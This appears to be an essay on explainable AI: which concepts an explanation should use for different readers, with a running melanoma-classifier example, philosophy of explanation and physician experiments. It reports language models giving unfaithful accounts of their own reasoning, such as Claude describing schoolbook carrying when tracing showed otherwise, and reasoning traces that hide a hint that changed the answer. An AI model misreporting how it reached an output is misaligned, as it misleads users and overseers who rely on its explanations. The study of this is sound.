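# Whose concepts a model should use when it explains itself

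## Explanations, readers and vocabularies

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into making AI systems' outputs understandable to people. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules in fields such as medicine and geology, and could fairly easily print the chain of rules behind any answer. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) recall in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that developers found these printouts hard to follow and that end users could make little of them, because human specialists did not recognise the reasoning. Modern neural networks learn from examples and store what they learn as millions or billions of numbers, so they have no chain of rules to print. Somebody has to choose the terms for describing what the network did, and terms that suit one person may be useless to another.

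In a fictional case, a clinic photographs a mole and gives the image to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier outputs "melanoma", the skin cancer that causes the most deaths. Four people want to know why. The patient hears that the mole has uneven colour and an irregular edge, and that it needs a biopsy. The dermatologist hears that it has an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of brown lines visible under a skin microscope. An auditor gets a table of the melanomas the classifier has missed, broken down by skin tone. The engineer who maintains the classifier gets a list of the internal features (patterns it has learned to detect) that were active when it processed the image.

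All of these accounts can be true at once, but they differ in content as well as wording. The patient's includes an instruction, the auditor's contains little about this mole, and the engineer's may include items nobody has a word for.

The case is invented, but its details are based on published work. The patient's words come from the ABCDE checklist for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolution). *SketchXplain* (2026) describes the checklist as accessible to lay people, but the study left out a timed test with these criteria because people need substantial training to use them. The auditor's table reflects the shortage of lesions from dark-skinned people in medical image collections, which *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) notes. The melanomas in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*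 also came mainly from patients with fair skin.

The *reader* of an explanation is the person it is for, and its *explanatory vocabulary* is the set of concepts it uses. A *lay user*, such as the patient, has no training in the subject of the decision or in AI. A *domain expert*, such as the dermatologist, has training in the subject but not necessarily in AI. An *auditor* must judge a system's conduct over many cases on behalf of others. An *overseer* is responsible for approving, correcting or stopping what a system does. In the clinic, the overseer could be the dermatologist for one mole and the medical director for the classifier as a whole.

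### Convincing and accurate

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is accurate. *Faithfulness* is how closely the explanation matches what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still stresses the difference.

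Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains a clean case of the two coming apart. Researchers traced the computations inside the language model Claude as it added 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit exactly. When a user asks how it got 95, Claude's reply describes the method from school, with a carried 1. A teacher would accept that reply, and it is not what the tracing found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people but had to find its own way of doing it. (The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so even the better account is partial.)

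An unfaithful explanation of how a model added 36 and 59 harms nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

They also argue that asking people can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A user study can't settle it either by showing that people make better decisions with explanations. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, since the nicer-looking highlights go with the right answers, but they would learn nothing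 about how the model works.

So researchers use indirect tests, which do not all measure the same thing. In an older kind of test, they delete the words that an explanation names and check whether the output changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that this works for language models, whose answers vary between runs and can change because of a missing comma. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that standard, language models' explanations of themselves do carry information. But Claude's schoolbook explanation of addition, in which it carries the 1, would probably pass too, because someone who believes it will predict Claude's next sum correctly for as long as Claude adds correctly. That may be enough for a reader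 who only needs to know what the system will do next, but it is not enough for an engineer trying to fix how Claude adds.

Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations will probably never be perfectly faithful, and want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree. Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms in a diagnosis may convince a lay user, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind them.

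*Verifiability* is how far an explanation lets its reader check whether the output is right. The dermatologist can look at the pigment network and the patient can look at the edge of the mole, but the engineer's list gives neither of them anything to check. *Over-reliance* means accepting an output when it is wrong. Plausible explanations can encourage it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive although its answer was wrong.

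### The main forms of explanation

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. One method, Grad-CAM, starts with the patterns that the network's last image-processing layer detects. It measures how strongly a score, such as the one for "melanoma", responds to each pattern. It then adds the patterns together, weighted by those responses, and keeps only the positive values.

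Such maps can mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared several methods with a simple edge detector, which uses no model, and some of the pictures were strikingly similar. For the methods closest to the edge detector, the maps barely changed when researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one. Young and colleagues observe that a map that only traces a skin lesion's outline can be mistaken for clinical insight, because dermatologists do look at the border.

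Grad-CAM passed those checks, and Young and colleagues used it on melanoma classifiers they had trained. Two of these had the same score for telling melanomas from harmless moles. One correctly classified an image as melanoma with 99.9% confidence. The other classified the same image as a harmless mole with 99.6% confidence, and its Grad-CAM map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues seem right to conclude that a map highlighting the corners is a reason to ignore the output, but that a map highlighting the lesion doesn't yet show that the classifier has learned anything medical.

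**Feature weights** are numbers that show how far each input pushed the output up or down. SHAP borrows from game theory, treating the inputs as players in a team and averaging what each adds when it joins every possible combination of the others. With *d* inputs there are 2^(*d*−1) combinations for each one, so in practice programs take a sample. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case.

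**Named concepts.** A *concept-based explanation* uses named, human-defined properties in place of pixels, words or internal numbers. "Atypical pigment network" is one such property.

An explanation by similar cases shows the reader earlier examples that resemble the new one. According to Preece and colleagues, subject-matter experts have traditionally favoured this form. It can also include near misses, such as a very similar mole that the classifier called harmless.

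**Reasoning traces and self-explanations** come from language models, so the clinic's image classifier offers neither. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before giving its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that a trace often reads like a logical derivation but omits things that affected the result. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which a model changes its answer to match a misleading hint added to the prompt, but its trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. A *self-explanation* is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because the model produces them by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process.

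The engineer's list of active features is a newer form of explanation, with less evidence behind it than it appears to have. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut that to 1 in 30. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, including one that lists active features with a description of each. None of them improved predictions of the effect of such edits, compared with reading the conversation alone.

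The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For one tool, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The readers in this experiment were AI agents, and similar tools have helped to uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, so it would be rash to dismiss the tools. Still, a list of active features does not seem to explain why a model behaved as it did.

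### Six roles, and an objection

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort readers by their relation to the system. In the clinic their six roles would fall out roughly like this:

- *Creators* build or own the system: the engineer and the software company.
- *Operators* feed it inputs and receive its outputs: the clinic staff who photograph the mole.
- *Executors* make decisions that the output informs.
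- *Decision subjects* are the people whom those decisions affect: the patient.
- *Data subjects* are the people whose personal data trained the system: earlier patients.
- *Examiners* audit or investigate it.

No one is named as the executor because it is hard to say who fills that role. Tomsett and colleagues report debating this question for a medical system much like this one. The doctor recommends the treatment and is responsible for it, but the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child, decides whether to have it.

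People in different roles need different information. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish explainability, an account of why the system gave its outputs, from transparency, information about its inner workings and training data. Data subjects never see the outputs, so only transparency helps them. Examiners need both, and they also need the system to store its past explanations or reproduce them exactly, because they audit past outputs.

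Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) give another list in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, with five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. They also gathered more than 100 publications that present explanation as the way to meet some need of these groups, and most offered no evidence for this.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to grouping readers by role. A role describes what someone does with a system, but designers also use it to assume what that person knows. "Executor" covers both the doctor and the patient, though the two need different explanations. An auditor might want the case-by-case detail that designers reserve for engineers, without having an engineer's training. Ranking people from novice to expert doesn't fix this, because a single scale leaves out what someone knows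 from living with an illness.

Their alternative describes knowledge by its kind and its context. Formal knowledge comes from long study of written theory, instrumental knowledge from practice with tools, and personal knowledge from a person's own life and values. The contexts are machine learning, the data domain (whatever the data are about) and the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings. Fitted to the mole, the grid might look like this:

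| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training a network | Practice with standard software | Tricks picked up on the job |
| Data domain | The textbook theory of skin disease | Practice in reading images of lesions | Having had a mole removed |
| Milieu | Research on unequal access to care | Everyday use of AI products | The values of one's own community |

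Suresh and colleagues then list needs separately, so that any reader can have any need. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The next has seven objectives, including debugging the model, acting on its output and contesting a decision, and the lowest has five concrete tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. The interpretability literature had mostly served people like the researchers who wrote it. Of the 58 papers the team coded with this scheme, 21 dealt with debugging, 7 dealt with contesting a decision, and only 4 mentioned readers with formal knowledge of the social setting.

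### Two awkward readers

Suppose that the hospital asks a radiologist to audit the mole classifier. On the role list, the radiologist is an examiner, who needs stored decisions, facts about the training data and the chance to run what-if tests. That seems right, but it leaves open which words to use. The knowledge grid helps with that choice. A radiologist has formal training in medicine and years of practice with diagnostic images, but perhaps little experience of skin lesions. The explanation can use "missed cancers per hundred" without defining it, but should probably define "atypical pigment network".

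Some of the radiologist's practice should carry over to the audit. Suresh and colleagues cite research in which medical practitioners drew on their experience of other clinical technology to devise test cases for an AI assistant. But their grid is coarse here, with a single row for the data domain that the radiologist only partly fits. Neither scheme captures the risk that a radiologist will read one image at a time, as radiologists usually do, when the audit depends on rates over hundreds of patients.

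Now suppose the patient is a machine-learning engineer. This person is a decision subject on the role list, and perhaps an executor, but not a creator, since someone else built the classifier. The list has no place to record that this patient could follow a much fuller explanation than "uneven colour".

It would also be a mistake to show the patient the active features just because they can read them. The patient is deciding whether to have a biopsy, and the features hardly help with that. Their training does let them use evidence that another patient might find opaque, such as the error rate on similar moles, or whether a saliency map highlights the mole or the corner of the photograph. Suresh and colleagues handle this reader better because they ask about knowledge and need separately, but they don't give a rule for when the two call for different explanations. Here the explanation should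 be chosen for what the patient needs, within the limits of what they can understand, but that is a judgement about one case.

### What readers ask for

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, put the question to 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes, and the researchers turned the answers into a "Stakeholder Playbook" for developers. All 18 professionals were in mid-career or beyond and had postgraduate degrees, so the interviews are decent evidence about people like the engineer but weak evidence about the patient.

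All but two people had experience of more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) similarly argues that professional titles can divide people with similar goals.

Only about half wanted explanations at all, or better ones than they had been getting. More often they asked what data had trained the system and whether it matched the cases they were working on. (The literature review in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) finds that people in several other studies also wanted to know about the data.) Many preferred to "poke around" by changing an input to see what else changed, or to ask a developer. Some needed an account they could pass on to someone else, such as a commander.

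They also needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Hoffman and colleagues stress edge cases, situations near the limits of what a system can handle, and want trainers to teach users to sense when one is coming. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a classifier that rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were ink markings on the skin beside them. A dermatologist who knows this can wipe off the ink and take the photograph again.

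## What makes a vocabulary right for a reader

Readers' requests are a guide to what they need, but they don't settle which words an explanation should use. A patient may ask for plain language and then make a worse choice with it. A vocabulary can be tested for faithfulness, verifiability, familiarity (whether the reader knows the words) and decision value (whether the reader decides better with them). All four tests matter, but a bad explanation can pass any one of them.

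### How each test fails alone

Familiarity is the easiest criterion to satisfy. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people will accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. For example, a patient could understand every word of "The mole was classified as melanoma because it met the classifier's criteria for melanoma" and still learn nothing about why it was classified that way.

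In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) imagine a system that predicts traffic jams from street cameras. Its simple rule for one junction is that more activity in a certain set of pixels means a jam is more likely. If those pixels show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, a traffic planner can work out that roadworks on that road might spoil the predictions. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule is just as simple and just as true, but the planner can't use it. In an intermediate case, the pixels show a car park across the city, and the planner knows what a car park is but not why this one should matter.

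An explanation that readers can verify is not enough when they have to judge the system as well as the case in front of them. Gilpin and colleagues describe a saliency map that highlights the hospital's name on a cancer image, because the model has learned to rely on where the image was taken. Suppose the explanation outlined the tumour instead. A radiologist could confirm the tumour and would be right to accept the diagnosis. But another hospital, deciding whether to buy the system, would not learn from such outlines that the model depends on the name on the image.

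Decision value has a different weakness, because a text can raise it just by being persuasive. If a system is right in 90% of cases and a person in 70%, any text that persuades the person to accept every output will raise their accuracy to 90%. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) suspect that something like this happened in a group of studies that reported better decisions with explanations. In those studies, the AI was much better at the task than the people were, and people working with the AI and its explanations never did better than the AI alone.

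### An explanation as an answer

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar problem for decades. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) divides their theories into two kinds. In non-pragmatic theories, an explanation is the correct answer to a question. In pragmatic theories, it is a good answer for a particular audience, and a correct answer may be a bad one for that audience.

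A classic pragmatic theory is that of van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. For van Fraassen an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the words of the question don't show exactly what someone is asking. Three things do:

- The *topic* is the fact that needs explaining.
- The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives that the asker has in mind, including the topic itself.
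- The *relevance relation* determines what sort of fact would count as a reason.

An answer has the form "this topic, in contrast to the other alternatives, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that the topic is true, the alternatives are false, A is true, and A is the kind of reason the asker wanted. "Eve offered him an apple" answers why Adam ate the apple and not the pear, but someone who asks why he ate it when he could have refused may want his motives. The relevance relation, which determines the kind of reason wanted, can also change. "Why does the blood circulate?" can be answered by the heart's pumping or by the body's need for oxygen.

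The four people in the clinic can ask different questions about the same topic, the classifier's output of "melanoma". The patient wants to know why the output was not "harmless", with reasons that help in deciding whether to have a biopsy. The dermatologist may have the same contrast in mind but want an explanation in terms of clinical signs. An auditor might ask why the classifier flagged this mole and missed a similar one on darker skin. The engineer, who wants to know what happened inside the network, might ask why the classifier flagged a mole that last month's version passed.

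Some questions should not get a direct answer. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question arises only when accepted background knowledge implies that its topic is true and the alternatives are false. A patient who asks "Why do I have melanoma?" assumes a diagnosis that the classifier's output has not established, so the dermatologist should correct the question before explaining anything.

Van Fraassen is less confident about how to tell a good answer from a poor one, but offers three considerations. One is how probable A is. Another is how far A favours the topic over its rivals, which it can do without making the topic more probable. For example, a classifier might output "melanoma" for 40% of photographs, "harmless mole" for 40% and "other cancer" for 20%. Among photographs that show bleeding, the figures might be 35%, 5% and 60%. Bleeding makes the output "melanoma" slightly less common,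 but it is a good answer to "why melanoma and not harmless mole?" because it raises the odds of "melanoma" against "harmless mole" from even to seven to one.

The last consideration is whether a better answer makes A irrelevant. Van Fraassen borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which a university admits a smaller share of women than of men because women more often apply to the departments that reject most applicants. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate. "Because she is a woman" seems to explain why an applicant named Janet was rejected, but once an auditor knows that she applied to the history department, her sex adds nothing to the explanation.

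All of this helps with choosing the facts that go into an explanation, but less with choosing the words. "Atypical pigment network" and "an irregular mesh of brown lines" can report the same fact in answer to the same question. Van Fraassen lets background knowledge vary with the questioner and the audience, but he uses it to judge whether a question arises and how good an answer is, not whether the audience can follow the answer.

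### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that van Fraassen's theory puts no limits on the relevance relation. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, retell their example. The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is his dying on other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the stars and planets then counts as an answer. Since someone could invent a relation like this for any two true statements, the theory would let almost any true statement explain almost any other.

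Lloyd and Anderson, following the philosopher Alan Richardson, reply that this misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first limits what can count as a reason, and the asker's interests then select among what is left. Astrology fails at the first step, so a scientist should reject the question about Kennedy and the stars.

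Kitcher and Salmon also argue that if van Fraassen adds constraints strong enough to stop "anything goes", then theories must have some objective virtue besides fitting the observations, and that he would not accept this. Lloyd and Anderson answer that nobody, Kitcher and Salmon included, can tell which relations are objective except by consulting the best current theories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* finds the reply plausible but rather deflationary. If the reply is right, a scientific explanation is whatever uses currently approved claims and relations. That doesn't help when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything. Defenders of van Fraassen can respond that no better theory is available.

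The reply has a bigger gap when it is applied to AI. Dermatology limits the signs that bear on whether a mole is cancerous, but we can't learn from it which signs a particular classifier uses. An explanation that cites an atypical pigment network would pass van Fraassen's scientific filter even if the classifier had responded to the dark corners of the photograph. Someone has to test the classifier to rule that explanation out. So the objection still seems largely right about explanations of models, even though it seems to fail for explanations of moles.

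### How philosophers of explainable AI use the idea

Pragmatism is popular among these philosophers, but most have not adopted van Fraassen's theory unchanged. Nyrup and Robinson come closest. They hold that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences some purpose requires. They think explanations vary in their contrast classes, among other ways. They want four questions answered before anyone calls a system explainable: who the audience is and why it needs an explanation, which inferences it must be able to draw, what information it needs to draw them, and who will supply that information.

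The purpose need not be one that the audience has chosen. It comes from the conversation in which people are discussing the system, so a regulator and a software company can disagree about what patients *should* be able to do with an explanation. (Who has the authority to settle that is a separate question.)

Nyrup and Robinson respond directly to Kitcher and Salmon with a case in which an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma. The relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. Nyrup and Robinson accept that astrological information would then be a good explanation. They add that this is almost never the only purpose, and that giving relatives nothing more would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. The drawback of their concession is that the need for faithfulness then depends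 on the purpose, so somebody has to notice when a purpose requires it and insist on it.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, also matches explanations to questions, but builds on David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science. Zednik starts from the idea that a system is opaque only to someone who lacks the knowledge they need. When a bank uses a system to score loan applicants, the clerk who types in the data asks *what* the system does, for example which date format it takes. The loan officer, the applicant and the regulator ask *why* it does it, and the engineer asks *how*.

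Zednik concludes from this that an engineer needs to know about internal variables, such as one named INCOME, while an applicant needs to know about income itself. For many readers, then, making a system transparent means describing the world the system has learned about and leaving out its internal workings. But Zednik sets aside differences between people in the same role, so Suresh and colleagues' complaint about roles applies here too.

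Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rejects van Fraassen's theory in a footnote as lacking any objectivity. The pragmatic turn Páez proposes is towards understanding. Páez argues that an explanation in the traditional sense must be true, and that nobody has enough access to a deep neural network to give a true explanation of one of its decisions. Understanding is less strict, since scientists understand gases or planets partly through idealised models that are literally false. A doctor might similarly understand a classifier through a simplified model of it. Páez also points out that a novice in science is expected to become an expert eventually, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist.

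The claim about access now looks too strong, since Anthropic recovered part of such an explanation when it traced how Claude adds two numbers. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher had already argued in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that artificial neural networks are explainable.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network, has a definition of a valid explanation that doesn't mention the reader. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts four conditions from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. A valid explanation is about the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain, and makes predictions that could turn out false. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that an explanation must match the model's steps as well as its outputs. Claude's schoolbook account of addition, which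 involves carrying the 1, doesn't meet this requirement because it gives the right sums but describes different steps from the ones the model uses.

Zednik could accept all four conditions for an engineer's explanation and still deny that an applicant needs that kind of explanation, so there is less conflict here than it might seem. The main disagreement is with Páez, over whether a partly false description of a model can be a good explanation of it. That seems doubtful for a reader who has to repair the model, but such a description may be fine for one who has to decide what to do about a mole, provided that the simplification doesn't change the decision.

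### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld argue that when a person makes a decision with advice from an AI, an explanation is useful only so far as it lets the person verify the advice. They think that much of this debate misses this point, and that whether the explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant to how well the person decides. They exclude debugging and auditing from the claim.

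Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through, and without an explanation a person must either solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line, accept the answer if it holds up, and do the hard work only on mazes where the line runs into a wall. The pair can then beat both the person alone and the AI alone, even if the AI is usually the worse of the two. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance. (A line that hits a wall shows that the AI's path is wrong, but there may still be another way through.)

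Fok and Weld went through published experiments and listed 29 comparisons. In 21 of them, people with explanations failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three more, they outperformed both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other five were clear successes: trivia questions, questions answerable from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Fok and Weld judged that only in these five did the explanation let people check the answer.

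This pattern comes from sorting results that other researchers had already published, and trivia and mazes differ from predicting reoffending in more than one way. The pattern is good evidence that listing the factors behind a prediction rarely helps, but weaker evidence that checking fully explains the successes.

Fok and Weld describe verification as a spectrum, and where an explanation falls on it depends partly on the reader's characteristics. Vocabulary matters because a dermatologist can check for an "atypical pigment network", while most patients wouldn't know what to look for. But a dermatologist who finds the network has confirmed only a sign of cancer, and confirming the cancer itself takes a biopsy. Fok and Weld count medicine among the fields where explanations mostly don't allow verification. In such fields, a well-chosen word can at most give the reader a piece of evidence,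 and the reader still has to judge how strong it is.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) answers this with decision theory. The paper describes a decision by the possible states of the world *s*, their probabilities, the available actions *a*, and a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for each action in each state. In its medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and skipping the biopsy scores a fixed ε between 0 and 1. An ideal physician orders the biopsy when the probability of disease is above ε.

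Let *V* be whatever the physician gets to see. The expected score of someone who makes perfect use of it is

*R*(*V*) = the average, over everything *V* might show, of max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V*]

and the best expected score without it is

*R*(∅) = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

The value of the information is the difference, *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

Guo and colleagues then prove that an ideal reader who already has the model's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation. A program computes the explanation from those inputs and that prediction, and processing information can lose some of it but can't add any. So anyone who claims that an explanation helps is assuming that its readers can't get everything out of the data themselves. The value of a wording therefore depends on the particular limits of the person reading it.

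They separate three quantities. The *theoretic value* is the most anyone could gain by using the data for this decision, and it doesn't depend on the explanation. The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain that people's own judgement misses. The *behavioural value* is the effect of showing people the explanation.

Guo and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation for a model trained on hospital records and chest X-rays. With ε set at 0.5, the theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without the data. Taken alone, the most similar earlier cases carried more information about the patient than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations fell far short of 0.12. A physician would still have to get most of the benefit from the X-ray and the record.

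The method needs a correct answer and a scoring rule, so it suits interpreting a biopsy better than helping a patient contest a decision or make sense of an illness. A positive behavioural value may also come from blind trust. Comparing it with the other two quantities can show how much room for improvement there was, but not whether people gained by reading the explanation or by deferring to it.

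### One sign in two wordings

A small invented example shows how a reader's limits can reverse the ranking of two explanations. A model is right in 70% of cases. Accepting a right answer pays 1, accepting a wrong one costs 2, and deferring (passing the case to someone else) pays 0. Someone who accepts everything gets, on average,

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.10.

Now the model also reports a technical sign, which appears in 80% of the cases where the model is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. A domain expert accepts when the sign is there and defers when it isn't, which yields

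0.7 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.56 − 0.18 = 0.38.

With these payoffs, accepting an answer makes sense only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of being right. The sign raises that chance from 70% to about 86%, and its absence lowers it to 40%, so the expert's rule is the best one available. A lay user who can't read the sign keeps accepting every answer, and their average payoff stays at 0.10.

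Suppose a writer then puts the sign into plain language and blurs it on the way. The plain description fits 70% of the right cases and 40% of the wrong ones. A lay user who acts on it gets

0.7 × 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.49 − 0.24 = 0.25.

| Reader | No explanation | Technical wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Lay user | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The plain wording is strictly less informative than the technical sign, because someone could produce it by adding noise to the sign, reporting it in 82% of the cases where it is present and in 22% of those where it is absent. An ideal reader would never prefer the plain wording, and the expert loses 0.13 per case by switching to it. But the lay user gains 0.15 per case from the plain wording and nothing from the technical sign. Teaching the lay user to read the technical sign would add another 0.13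 per case, so a lesson may be more worthwhile than a translation for someone who sees hundreds of cases.

The example assumes that both readers know how reliable their sign is and act on it sensibly, which only experiments with experts and lay users can check. The result also depends on how much detail the plain version loses. If the plain version fitted 60% of right cases and 50% of wrong ones, the lay user would get 0.12, barely more than with no explanation.

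Whether an explanation helps also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were 1 instead of 2, accepting everything would yield 0.40. The expert would still do better by using the technical sign, which would yield 0.47, but a lay user who followed the plain wording would get 0.37 and would do better to ignore it.

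## How expertise changes what an explanation does

In that example, the domain expert could read the technical sign and the lay user couldn't, and the result followed from arithmetic. Real readers are harder to sort, because someone can know the subject and not AI, or the reverse, as when a machine-learning engineer has a mole checked. *Task expertise*, meaning training in the subject of the decision, gives a reader something to compare the system's output with. *AI expertise* gives a reader some idea of what an error rate or a feature weight means. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, and several of their results are weaker than they look.

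### Arrows on chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that recruited 223 physicians in the United States and Canada and analysed the answers of 222. About half were radiologists. The rest worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Each physician reviewed eight cases, each with a short patient history, written findings and a proposed diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. In fact, a senior radiologist on the team had prepared all of the advice, including the arrows,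 and it was always correct.

The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the arrows had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below 0.05. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the non-radiologists benefited significantly.

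That doesn't show that the arrows helped one group more than the other. A direct test would need a term in the statistical model for the combination of arrows and specialty, and the published models have none. But a rough test is possible using the p-values, which imply standard errors of about 2.8 points for the non-radiologists' gain and 2.2 for the radiologists'. The standard error of the difference between the gains is then about 3.5 points, while the difference is only 2.25. So the arrows may have helped the non-radiologists by as much as 9 points more, or the radiologists by nearly 5 points more. The experiment is decent evidence that arrows help physicians in general, but weak evidence about which group gains more.

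The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and the AI label, they agreed with the correct diagnosis 94.61% of the time. On the hardest case, the arrows seem to have helped them considerably too. (Technical problems and a normal X-ray with nothing to mark left only six of the eight cases in the analysis, so one hard case is a large share of the evidence.)

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the pattern has to do with vocabulary. A radiologist may already know from the written findings where to look, in which case an arrow would add nothing. An emergency department doctor may find it harder to match the same text to the image, so the arrow helps by showing where on the image the text refers to. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because the experiment didn't compare arrows alone with text alone for each group.

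The experiment's measure of accuracy also has a problem. The physicians said whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis, and since it was always correct, agreeing counted as being accurate. An arrow that helped a doctor see the abnormality would therefore get the same score as one that only made the advice look more authoritative. In the team's previous study, which used the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice. The gain of 5.66 points could have come from better checking or from more compliance, and the experiment needed to include wrong advice to tell which.

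### Years of practice

The next experiment has a setting similar to the clinic in the running example. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 skin-microscope images each, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. In one round, the dermatologists saw the images with only a classifier's diagnosis. In the next, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation, which named a sign that dermatologists themselves use and marked where it was.

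The dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations (p = 0.013). Each of the 16 images was worth 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was a little less than half an image. Thirty-four dermatologists did better, 22 did the same and 20, about a quarter, did worse, even though the explanations used their profession's own terms. Some of those declines will be chance variation over so few images.

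Part of the gain may also have come from seeing the images again, since the round with explanations always came last. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But the research they cite is about radiology, and a second round gives physicians more practice at the task even if they remember none of the images.

Dermatologists with more years of experience gained no more from the explanations than those with fewer. Among the 61 dermatologists in that analysis, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08). In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, the more experienced dermatologists had gained more. The team thinks the difference may lie in how they measured experience. In 2024 they asked how often people used dermoscopy (examination under a skin microscope) and whether they did research on it. In 2025 they counted years as a dermatologist.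 Someone can practise for twenty years and seldom use dermoscopy, so the earlier measure seems closer to the skill needed to read these explanations. This illustrates Suresh and colleagues' complaint about ranking people from novice to expert.

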